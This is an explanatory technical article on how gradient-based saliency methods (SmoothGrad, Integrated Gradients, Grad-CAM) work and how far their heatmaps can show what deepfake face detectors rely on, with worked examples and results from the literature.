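# Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad as checks on what image classifiers rely on

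## What a saliency map is asked to prove about an image classifier

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a value for how much it mattered to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture, with the strongest colours on the most important parts. Two of the many methods for computing one are SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-by-pixel maps over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Both use gradients, which measure how the classifier's output responds to small changes.

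Developers and researchers use saliency maps to check what a classifier relies on. Accuracy doesn't show this, because a classifier can reach a right answer through something irrelevant in the image. A map that is bright over a relevant part of the image seems to rule that out. Detectors of fake faces, which label a face image or video frame real or fake, are a good example. In *Explainable deepfake detection across different modalities*, Momin, Sufian and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for such checks: people in law enforcement, media verification and cybersecurity have to act on verdicts whose basis they cannot see. They present Grad-CAM as one remedy because its heatmaps emphasise altered parts of the face, such as the lips or eyes.

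### Scores, gradients and feature maps

An image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers. A neural network passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a raw score for each class, the logit. A detector needs only one logit: a large positive value means "fake" and a large negative value means "real". The sigmoid function then converts the logit $z$ to a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

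$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. In detectors with two outputs, one per class, the probability depends on the difference between the two logits.

Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the logit from 2.000 to 2.003. The logit then changes by about 0.3 per unit of change in that pixel. The gradient is the full list of such rates, one for every number in the image, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole list using the chain rule of calculus, so there is no need to nudge the pixels one at a time. The gradient describes only small changes, so painting over a pixel whose gradient is near zero may still change the logit a great deal.

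Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all 64 as input.

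Between convolutional layers, pooling steps typically keep only the largest value in each small window, which roughly halves the height and width of the grid. Five halvings reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid. The cells keep their arrangement, so the top-left cell still responds mainly to the top left of the image. A researcher can therefore stretch a late feature map back over the image and see roughly where a response came from.

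### Fake faces and FaceForensics++

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts fake faces into four kinds. A face swap puts one person's identity onto another person's face and keeps the second person's pose, expression, lighting and background. Reenactment keeps the identity and animates the face with someone else's pose and expression. Entire face synthesis generates a new face from random noise. Attribute editing changes features such as hair colour without changing identity or expression. The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) uses "reenactment" more broadly for any real face that software causes to move or speak, including faces driven by audio or text, whereas the benchmark *Celeb-DF++* (2025) treats audio-driven talking faces as a separate kind.

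These differences matter for saliency maps because they determine where traces of forgery can be. A swap leaves a boundary where the new face meets the original picture. A reenactment may alter little beyond the mouth. In a wholly generated face, every pixel is synthetic, so no part of the image is more fake than the rest.

Much of the work on detectors uses the *FaceForensics++* dataset, which Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) built from 1,000 real YouTube videos. They screened the videos by hand for nearly front-on, unobstructed faces, then ran four manipulation methods on them. FaceSwap and DeepFakes swap faces; Face2Face and NeuralTextures reenact them, and the team applied NeuralTextures only to the mouth region. This produced 4,000 fake videos with more than 1.8 million manipulated images. Each fake comes with a mask of the pixels the software modified, and the videos are available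 uncompressed, lightly compressed and heavily compressed. The dataset contains no wholly generated faces.

Rössler and colleagues cropped each frame to the face with a margin around it and trained several networks on the crops. The best was Xception, a convolutional network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. It classified 99.26% of test images correctly without compression, 95.73% under light compression and 81.00% under heavy compression. The 204 people in their user study, who were mostly computer science students and had two to six seconds per image, classified 68.69%, 66.57% and 58.73% correctly, respectively.

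A detector's accuracy depends on the mix of images and on the probability at which its label switches to "fake". In a collection with four fakes to every real video, a program that labels everything fake is right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes a detector catches against the share of real images it wrongly flags, as the switching point moves from strict to lenient. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. Perfect separation gives 1, while guessing or labeling everything fake gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank real images as more fake than the fakes.

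### Shortcuts and why a test set can miss them

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the data but is not the evidence that the developers want the model to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would each have been enough to tell them apart, and the network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved.

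The usual test of a classifier could not have exposed this. Developers commonly split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain the collection's accidental regularities. All three rules score highly on such a test, so the score cannot distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and poorly on scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Birchfield produced the same effect on purpose by adding a small white square to every training photograph of a car and to none of a cat. The classifier scored 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on images without it.

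Collections of real and generated images contain many such cues, most of them harder to see than a white square. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes datasets in which every real picture is a JPEG, a format that discards some detail, while the generated pictures are in a lossless format. A detector can separate the two by their compression traces without learning anything about generation. In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues confirmed that detectors learn from compression and image size on GenImage, a general dataset of generated images. For faces, *RobustSora* (2025) lists compression artefacts, lighting and dataset-specific colour among the cues found in earlier work.

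More recent results show how much a detector's performance can depend on the kind of forgery in its training data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Xception on one kind of fake at a time and tested it on four kinds in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*. The table gives the AUC values.

| Training fakes | Tested on swaps | Tested on reenactments | Tested on wholly generated faces | Tested on edited faces |
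|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 0.983 | 0.871 | 0.862 | 0.980 |
| Reenactments | 0.862 | 0.998 | 0.677 | 0.377 |
| Wholly generated faces | 0.770 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The reenactment detector scores almost perfectly on reenactments but worse than chance on edited faces, so a developer who tested it only on reenactments would miss the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to shortcuts, and they have some direct evidence. They identified the few directions in the network's internal features that best distinguish one forgery method from another. With only those directions, the detector kept most of its performance on reenactments, but its performance on the other kinds of forgery collapsed. Damping the neurons most aligned with those directions raised the AUC on edited faces from 0.377 to 0.907 without retraining. The remedy is less general than this result suggests, because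 on another network, ResNet50, it raised the AUC only from 0.403 to 0.406.

Their use of "shortcut" is also broader than the definition above. The seam around a swapped face is good evidence of a swap, even though a wholly generated face has no seam. A detector that relies on the seam is narrow, which is a different fault from relying on file compression. Either fault lowers AUC on new forgeries, so the drop alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible. A saliency map looks attractive here because it is supposed to show the cue, or at least its location, without a new dataset.

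### From a heatmap to a verdict on the model

A developer might draw saliency maps for a dozen fakes, find the mouth bright in all of them, and conclude that the detector decides for good reasons. That conclusion depends on three premises.

1. The map is faithful to the model: the parts it marks are the parts that actually move the model's output.
2. The highlighted region holds meaningful evidence, and that evidence is what the model uses there.
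3. This holds across the images that the model will meet, including those for which nobody has drawn a map.

A developer who sees only one saliency map can easily take its faithfulness for granted. Gowrisankar and Thing (2023), in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, applied three explanation methods to the same real face and the same Xception detector. Grad-CAM pointed towards the nose. SOBOL, which measures how the output varies as random masks disturb the image, emphasised the left eye, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies, picked out some hair. The methods define importance differently, so the disagreement does not prove any of them wrong. Still, a developer with only one of these maps would have formed an account of the detector that depended on the method used.

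Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which pixels affected the model's output, not which property of those pixels mattered. The mouth of a reenacted face may contain badly drawn teeth, but the same pixels also carry compression traces, a colour balance and a level of blur, any of which could affect the logit. If all the fakes in a dataset went through one video encoder and the real images through another, a detector could rely on the encoder's traces in the mouth as well as in the wall behind it. A heatmap that highlights the mouth would not show whether the detector relied on those traces or on the teeth.

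Conclusions about future images depend on how the inspected images were sampled. Maps on reenacted faces don't show how a detector behaves on wholly generated ones, and the 0.998 and 0.677 in the table above come from the same network. Even within one kind of forgery, a dozen images may be unrepresentative, particularly if the developer chose them because their maps were easy to read.

### Faithfulness, localisation and plausibility

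Discussions of saliency maps often confuse three properties, although a map can have one without the others. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model relies on. Localisation is how much the map overlaps a region that someone chose in advance, such as the mouth or the edited area. Plausibility is whether the map looks sensible to a person. When Momin and colleagues credit Grad-CAM with emphasising altered lips or eyes, they describe localisation, which readers may easily mistake for faithfulness.

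Localisation is the easiest of the three to measure when the right region is known. In ordinary object recognition, a researcher can draw a box around the dog and count how often the map's peak falls inside it. Gowrisankar and Thing argue that this procedure cannot work for fake faces, because nobody can say beforehand which areas make a face count as real or fake. The masks in FaceForensics++, which record where the software changed pixels, only partly solve this problem. Real faces have no altered region, and a detector may legitimately use pixels outside the mask, for example by comparing an altered face with the untouched skin of the neck.

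A map with no connection to the model can also get a good localisation score. Rössler and colleagues cropped their images to 1.3 times the size of the face. If that factor applies to each side, the face box fills about 59% of the crop, and a map with the same value everywhere would put 59% of its total inside the box. A blob painted in the centre of every crop would score even higher. Conversely, a faithful map of a detector that relies on something in the background should score badly on localisation, and a developer who discarded the map for that reason would lose evidence of the detector's reliance on the background.

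Plausibility is even weaker evidence, because it depends on where the viewer expects forgeries to show. In the user study by Rössler and colleagues, people did little better than chance on heavily compressed images, and they did worse than chance on the NeuralTextures fakes except at the lowest video quality. Xception was far more accurate on the same dataset, so it must have used traces that most people miss. We have little reason to expect those traces to be where a person would look.

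Researchers have devised separate tests for the premises. To test faithfulness, they replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes, or they delete the highlighted region and measure how much the model's score changes. They also plant a wrong cue at a known place in the training data, which helps test both faithfulness and whether a viewer can tell from the map which evidence the model uses. To test whether a finding extends to new images, they compare results across many faces and several kinds of forgery.

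## Pixel gradients and how SmoothGrad averages out their noise

What these tests can show depends on what the values in a map measure. The plain gradient map is the simplest case, and SmoothGrad averages such maps. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified the gradient map by comparing a deep network to a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so pixels with larger weights matter more. A deep network has no fixed weight per pixel, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient.

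### From an image to a heatmap

Software computes a gradient map in seven steps.

1. Run the image through the trained network and keep the intermediate values of every layer.
2. Pick the output to explain. A detector with a single logit leaves no choice. With many classes, people usually pick the logit of the top-ranked class.
3. Run the backward pass from that logit to the pixels, which gives one signed number for each colour value.
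4. Take absolute values, or keep the signs.
5. Merge the three colour values of each pixel into one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude.
6. Cap the few largest values and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.
7. Turn the values into colours and lay them over the image.

Steps 4 to 7 change what a viewer sees. For example, if the gradient at one pixel is 0.3 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, the largest magnitude is 0.5, the average magnitude is 0.3, and the sum, which is the effect of raising all three colours together, is −0.1.

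The sign of a gradient is easy to misread. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer maps from everyday photographs when they dropped it. They suggest that the sign depends on context: a white ball on a dark background gives positive gradients, and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones. In a detector, a negative value at a dark pixel in the eye means that darkening the pixel further would raise the fake score, not that the eye is evidence of a real face. However, dropping the sign makes the maps for "real" and "fake" identical in a detector with one logit, because one score is the negative of the other.

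Capping limits the effect of a handful of pixels whose gradients are far larger than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that without it a map can be almost entirely black, and that a cap at the 99th percentile is enough to prevent this. In a 224 × 224 image, this cap gives the top 500 or so pixels the same colour, so the viewer can't see which was strongest. The usual display then runs from blue for the lowest values to red for the highest, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) describe in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*. Because the software rescales each image separately, a face with tiny gradients produces a map as vivid as a face with large ones.

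### Why the logit and not the probability

The step from logit to probability flattens the gradient when a classifier is confident. For a detector with one logit $z$ and probability $p$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

for each pixel value $x_i$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$, which corresponds to a logit of 9.2. A pixel that moves the logit by 0.3 per unit then moves the probability by 0.00003 per unit.

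Within a single gradient map this factor is the same for every pixel, so it disappears when the software rescales the colours. But above a logit of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the factor becomes zero and the map goes blank. A method that averages maps over several versions of an image would also give most weight to the versions on which the classifier is least sure. A copy at $p = 0.5$ would count 2,500 times as much as one at $p = 0.9999$. In *BayesGrad*, Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) used the raw score to explain predictions about molecules, because taking the gradient after the sigmoid made their results worse.

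Logits also have a weakness in classifiers with several outputs. The softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of the added function, which could look like any picture. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) concludes from this kind of ambiguity that probabilities are generally the better choice, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. Tests have not settled the question either. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024),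 the results of gradient methods varied considerably depending on which was used, though logits localised better.

Detectors of fake faces can avoid the dilemma. If a detector has a single output, the probability determines the logit, so nothing can be added to the logit without changing the probability. If it has two outputs, we can take the gradient of the "fake" logit minus the "real" logit. Anything added to both logits cancels, and the gradient does not contain the factor $p(1-p)$.

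### Sensitivity and contribution

Because a gradient describes only small changes, it can differ greatly from how much a pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$. Something similar can happen when a detector finds two flaws in a face and either alone would be enough for the same score. Small changes to one flaw then barely change the score, so both get a gradient near zero.

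One attempted repair, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear classifier, the product is exactly the amount the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network, it is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero, which usually means black. A black pixel therefore gets zero even if the classifier relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues note that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background, and that multiplying by the photograph can make the photograph's own edges appear in the map. The result also depends on how the software encodes brightness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs, one reading pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient-times-input maps differed even though their plain gradient maps were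 the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients instead. The user chooses a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and the software averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average slope between them is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets the full credit of 1. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues say that computing these values takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

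They also derived the method from axioms, one of which is that two inputs with interchangeable roles should get equal credit. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), several sets of axioms now lead to the same straight-line method, but each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The user must still choose a baseline, which is awkward for faces. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. In object recognition, such a score means that no object is present, but when a detector gives a near-zero probability of "fake", it is classifying the image as "real". A black baseline also gives black pupils no credit, just as gradient times input does.

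### Averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps usually look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over regions that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates too fast to be meaningful. They tracked one pixel's gradient as they gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping the noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, yet the gradient changed considerably. Part of the reason is the ReLU, a common operation that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLUs is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet.

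SmoothGrad replaces the single gradient with a local average:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$.
2. Make a copy of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every colour value.
3. Compute the signed gradient for the noisy copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients.
5. Average them value by value, then take magnitudes, merge colours, cap and display as before.

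In symbols, with $\varepsilon_k$ for the noise in copy $k$:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the noisy copies should stay within the valid range of pixel values.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, though they note that the ideal level varies from image to image. For an image that uses the full scale from 0 to 255, this is 26 to 51 brightness levels, which a viewer sees as heavy grain. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

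The team based these recommendations on how the maps looked. They inspected 200 randomly chosen photographs to judge whether the highlights stayed on the object, and pictures with two objects to see whether the maps distinguished between the objects. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for a numerical test, so they measured plausibility in the sense used earlier. Their explanation of why the method works was a conjecture, and they listed alternatives. The grain might accurately reflect a network's reliance on scattered pixels, or noise might affect some textures more than others. They couldn't explain why SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background.

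### A worked example with one input

A function of a single variable shows what averaging does:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to about 0.97 with a small ripple. The ripple changes $f$ by at most 0.1, but it makes the slope swing from −4 to 6 and back each time $x$ increases by 0.126. Someone who measured the slope only at a point where it is negative would conclude that raising $x$ lowers $f$.

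With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on $x$, the expected slope is

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = 1 + 5e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}\cos(50x)$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the exponential factor is about 0.000004, so the expected slope is almost exactly 1 at any starting point. But individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the average of 50 samples has a standard error of 0.5 and could easily be 0.5 or 1.5. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 1,250 samples. Although maps stop changing visibly after 50 samples, values at single pixels may still be far off.

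Unlike the sample count, the noise level changes the value that the average converges to. *AdaptGrad* (2024) derives this for SmoothGrad in general. In the example, the expected slope varies with the starting point as follows.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Range of the expected slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 6 |
| 0.01 | −3.4 to 5.4 |
| 0.02 | −2.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 at every point |

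The order of operations also matters. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients, so opposite fluctuations cancel. Akita and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as averaging the magnitudes, which gives about 3.2 instead of 1 in the example because the ripple no longer cancels.

VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, deliberately keeps the fluctuations by reporting the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies, which is 12.5 here. Another variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, has two definitions. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) squares each gradient before averaging, which gives 13.5 and mostly measures fluctuation. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) instead squares the average, which gives 1 and ranks pixels exactly as the magnitude of ordinary SmoothGrad does.

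If the first term of $f$ were $100x$ instead of $x$, the variable would matter far more, yet VarGrad would still be 12.5. In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) derived the general result that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient at the image. This makes it an odd measure of importance, although *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared far outperformed plain SmoothGrad in deletion tests.

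All these methods multiply the computation required. With 50 samples, each face takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, so maps for 1,000 faces take 50,000 of each. Smoothing Integrated Gradients in the same way, with 50 steps along each path, takes 2,500 forward and backward passes per face. The variants need no extra passes because they reuse the gradients SmoothGrad already computed.

### The gradient of a blurred function

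SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation when the number of samples is large. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of an averaged function:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] = \nabla f_\sigma(x), \qquad f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) contains a proof involving $f_\sigma$, a blurred version of the model. To evaluate $f_\sigma$ on a face, one would score many noisy copies of the face and average the scores. The blur therefore mixes the scores of neighbouring images rather than blurring the photograph itself. In the worked example, it removes the ripple, leaving $f_\sigma(x)$ practically equal to $x$.

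The same average also connects SmoothGrad to LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version called C-LIME, which alters the input with Gaussian noise and fits a linear function by least squares. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected result. For input $i$ it is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(f(a),\,a_i\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

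where $a$ is a noisy copy. SmoothGrad's value for a pixel thus measures how strongly the score rises and falls with that pixel among the noisy copies. One could estimate it without computing any gradients, and one can read the map as the best linear summary of the model over the range of the noise.

The result does not carry over directly to LIME as used on images. C-LIME leaves out LIME's distance weighting and its preference for short explanations. Agarwal and colleagues also ran their experiments on tables with 2 to 15 numerical columns, where about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree, whereas image LIME replaces whole superpixels, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), summing the gradient over each superpixel approximately recovers LIME's values for smooth models, but the gradient at the image itself can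 be a poor guide when the model is complicated. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) generalises the idea by treating many explanation methods as local approximations that differ in the neighbourhood they cover and the errors they penalise.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that SmoothGrad maps of similar images must be similar. Their bound on the difference is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by $\sigma$, so more noise gives steadier maps. This steadiness comes from averaging over noise, so a steady map is not evidence that the detector itself is steady.

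Seo and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with all this, namely that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the average into a series, which for one variable is

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

Seo and colleagues saw the series as the plain gradient plus higher derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing, but the series as a whole is the smoothed gradient. At a point where the slope in the worked example is 6, the terms at $\sigma = 0.1$ begin 6, −62.5, 390.6, and the complete sum is 1. The sum of only the first few terms would be far from that value. The expansion also needs a smooth function, whereas a ReLU network's higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Seo and colleagues rely on smooth functions that approximate the network, and they did not test the formula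 experimentally because the terms are impractical to compute.

### Whether the cleaner map is the truer one

If SmoothGrad describes a blurred model, a smooth map could hide something about the original. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the grain in a gradient map reflects the network's real dependence on sharp changes in its input. They measured graininess by a map's average spatial frequency, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, and used the change in this frequency as a proxy for how far a method departs from the original model. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency by 27% on a small ReLU network. When they trained a network with a rounded version of the ReLU, its plain gradient maps were about half as grainy, and SmoothGrad changed the frequency by only 3%. On ResNet50, a standard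 network for everyday photographs, the change was 6%.

So part of the grain comes from the network's design, and a developer who wants cleaner maps can change the network instead of the explanation. However, these results do not prove that SmoothGrad is unfaithful, because the proxy compares how grainy two maps are and ignores where they are bright. It also counts the plain gradient as perfectly faithful by definition, although the gradient is accurate only for very small changes. In the worked example, the slope at $x = 0$ is 6. For a step of 0.001 this predicts a rise of 0.006, which is correct. For a step of 0.5 it predicts a rise of 3, but the actual rise is 0.49. The smoothed slope of 1 is nearly right for the larger step but wrong for the smaller one. Which map is more accurate depends on the size of the change, and people who ask whether a detector relies on the mouth usually mean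 a change larger than one brightness level.

Averaging did not make explanations noticeably more accurate in one task where the correct explanation was known. Akita and colleagues trained 30 networks to recognise molecules that contain a particular ring of atoms, then scored how well each method ranked the ring's atoms above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Plain gradients scored 0.506 on average and SmoothGrad 0.514, a difference much smaller than the spread between networks. Molecules are very different from photographs, though, so the result may not apply to image classifiers.

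The structure in a clean map may also come from something other than the evidence that separates the classes. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient maps resemble objects because the logits implicitly model what images of each class look like. Maps became more structured when they trained networks to model this better, and less structured when they trained them to model it worse. If so, a detector's map could show a recognisable face partly because the network has learned what faces look like.

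### When the noise covers the traces of forgery

People still recognize a gazelle in a picture with 10% noise, and the network usually still classifies it as one. Akita and colleagues defend SmoothGrad for images because a noisy picture still looks natural, but they object to it for molecules because a noisy atom is no longer an atom. A detector of fake faces may be closer to the molecule case. Xception's accuracy drops sharply under heavy compression, which suggests that it used fine detail that compression removes. Strong noise can also hide such detail.

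How well SmoothGrad preserves a fine trace depends on how the detector responds to it. In a purely linear detector, the gradient is the same for every image, so SmoothGrad returns the correct weights at any noise level, however fine the pattern. The trace can be lost when parts of the network respond only within a narrow range. For example, a unit might react only when two neighbouring pixels differ by 2 to 6 brightness levels, and in a fake they might differ by 4. With noise of 10%, the difference between the two pixels varies with a standard deviation of 36 levels, so only about 4% of noisy copies, or 2 in 50, fall within the unit's range. The unit contributes nothing to the gradient on the other copies, so averaging nearly erases its contribution from the map. If the unit instead averages the difference over 100 separate pairs of pixels, about 42% of the copies fall within range. Real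 detectors pool information in this way to varying degrees, so the calculation shows how the loss can happen but not how large it is in Xception.

The remaining copies still produce a map, which may be bright around the eyes and mouth because these high-contrast features survive the noise, even if the detector relied on something finer in the original image. A developer can check for this by comparing the logit on the original with those on the noisy copies, which SmoothGrad already computes. If the logit is 5 on the original and stays near 5 on the copies, the blurred model at least matches the real one on this face. If it drops to around 0 or turns negative, the map describes a model that no longer detects the forgery. Lowering the noise to 1 or 2% of the range preserves more of the trace, but averaging then removes less of the grain.

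## How Grad-CAM turns feature maps into a region map

Grad-CAM avoids the graininess of pixel gradients by going back only as far as a late convolutional layer. At that layer, a 224 × 224 image is reduced to a grid of perhaps 7 × 7 cells, and Grad-CAM produces one value per cell. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layers as a compromise. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures rather than to parts of objects, and the fully connected layers that often follow no longer preserve position, because every output depends on every input.

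### From CAM to Grad-CAM

The method extends class activation mapping, or CAM, which works only on networks with a particular ending. In these networks, global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its mean, and one fully connected layer adds up the means with a separate weight for each. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, $w_k$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant. The logit is

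$$z = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of addition. The bracket on the right holds one number per cell, and those numbers are the CAM map. Their average plus $b$ is the logit, so the map shows exactly how much each cell adds to the logit. In a 7 × 7 grid, a cell with the value 5 adds 5/49, or about 0.1, to the logit.

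VGG-16, an older network for everyday photographs, has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps, so it has no single weight $w_k$ to use. A developer could replace those layers and retrain, but Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raises the network's classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM needs no retraining because it gets the weights from the gradient:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
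2. Pick a logit and run the backward pass from it to that layer, which gives one gradient for each cell of each feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight $a_k$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Set negative totals to zero, which is the ReLU operation again.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by blending smoothly between neighbouring cells, then rescale and colour it.

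In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k\Big)$$

In a network with the CAM ending, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ in every cell of feature map $k$, so the average is also $w_k/Z$. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by $Z$, and the rescaling in step 6 removes that factor. A Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while a typical SmoothGrad map takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues used it on systems that write captions and answer questions about pictures, and on a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses partly by face and hairstyle.

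### How much of a face one cell covers

One cell of a 7 × 7 grid corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. If the crop is 1.3 times as wide as the face, as in the experiments by Rössler and colleagues, the face spans about 5.4 cells. On a face 15 cm wide, one cell covers a square about 2.8 cm wide, roughly the width of an eye, and a 5 cm mouth spans less than two cells. Xception usually takes 299 × 299 pixel images and ends with a 10 × 10 grid, so each cell covers a square about 2 cm wide. Such a map can separate the mouth from the eyes, but not the teeth from the lips or the seam of a face swap from the cheek next to it.

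The cell's activation also depends on pixels far outside its square, because every convolutional layer mixes in neighbouring positions. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a network similar to VGG-16, trained with the bottom nine rows of its 14 × 14 final grid permanently disconnected from the layers that follow. Those nine rows correspond to the bottom 144 pixel rows of the image, but only the bottom 54 pixel rows lost all influence on the output. The 90 pixel rows above them still affected cells that remained connected. In a 224-pixel face crop, 90 pixels is about half the width of the face. Pixels near a cell's centre usually affect its activation more, but the mouth may still contribute to the activation of a bright cell over the nose.

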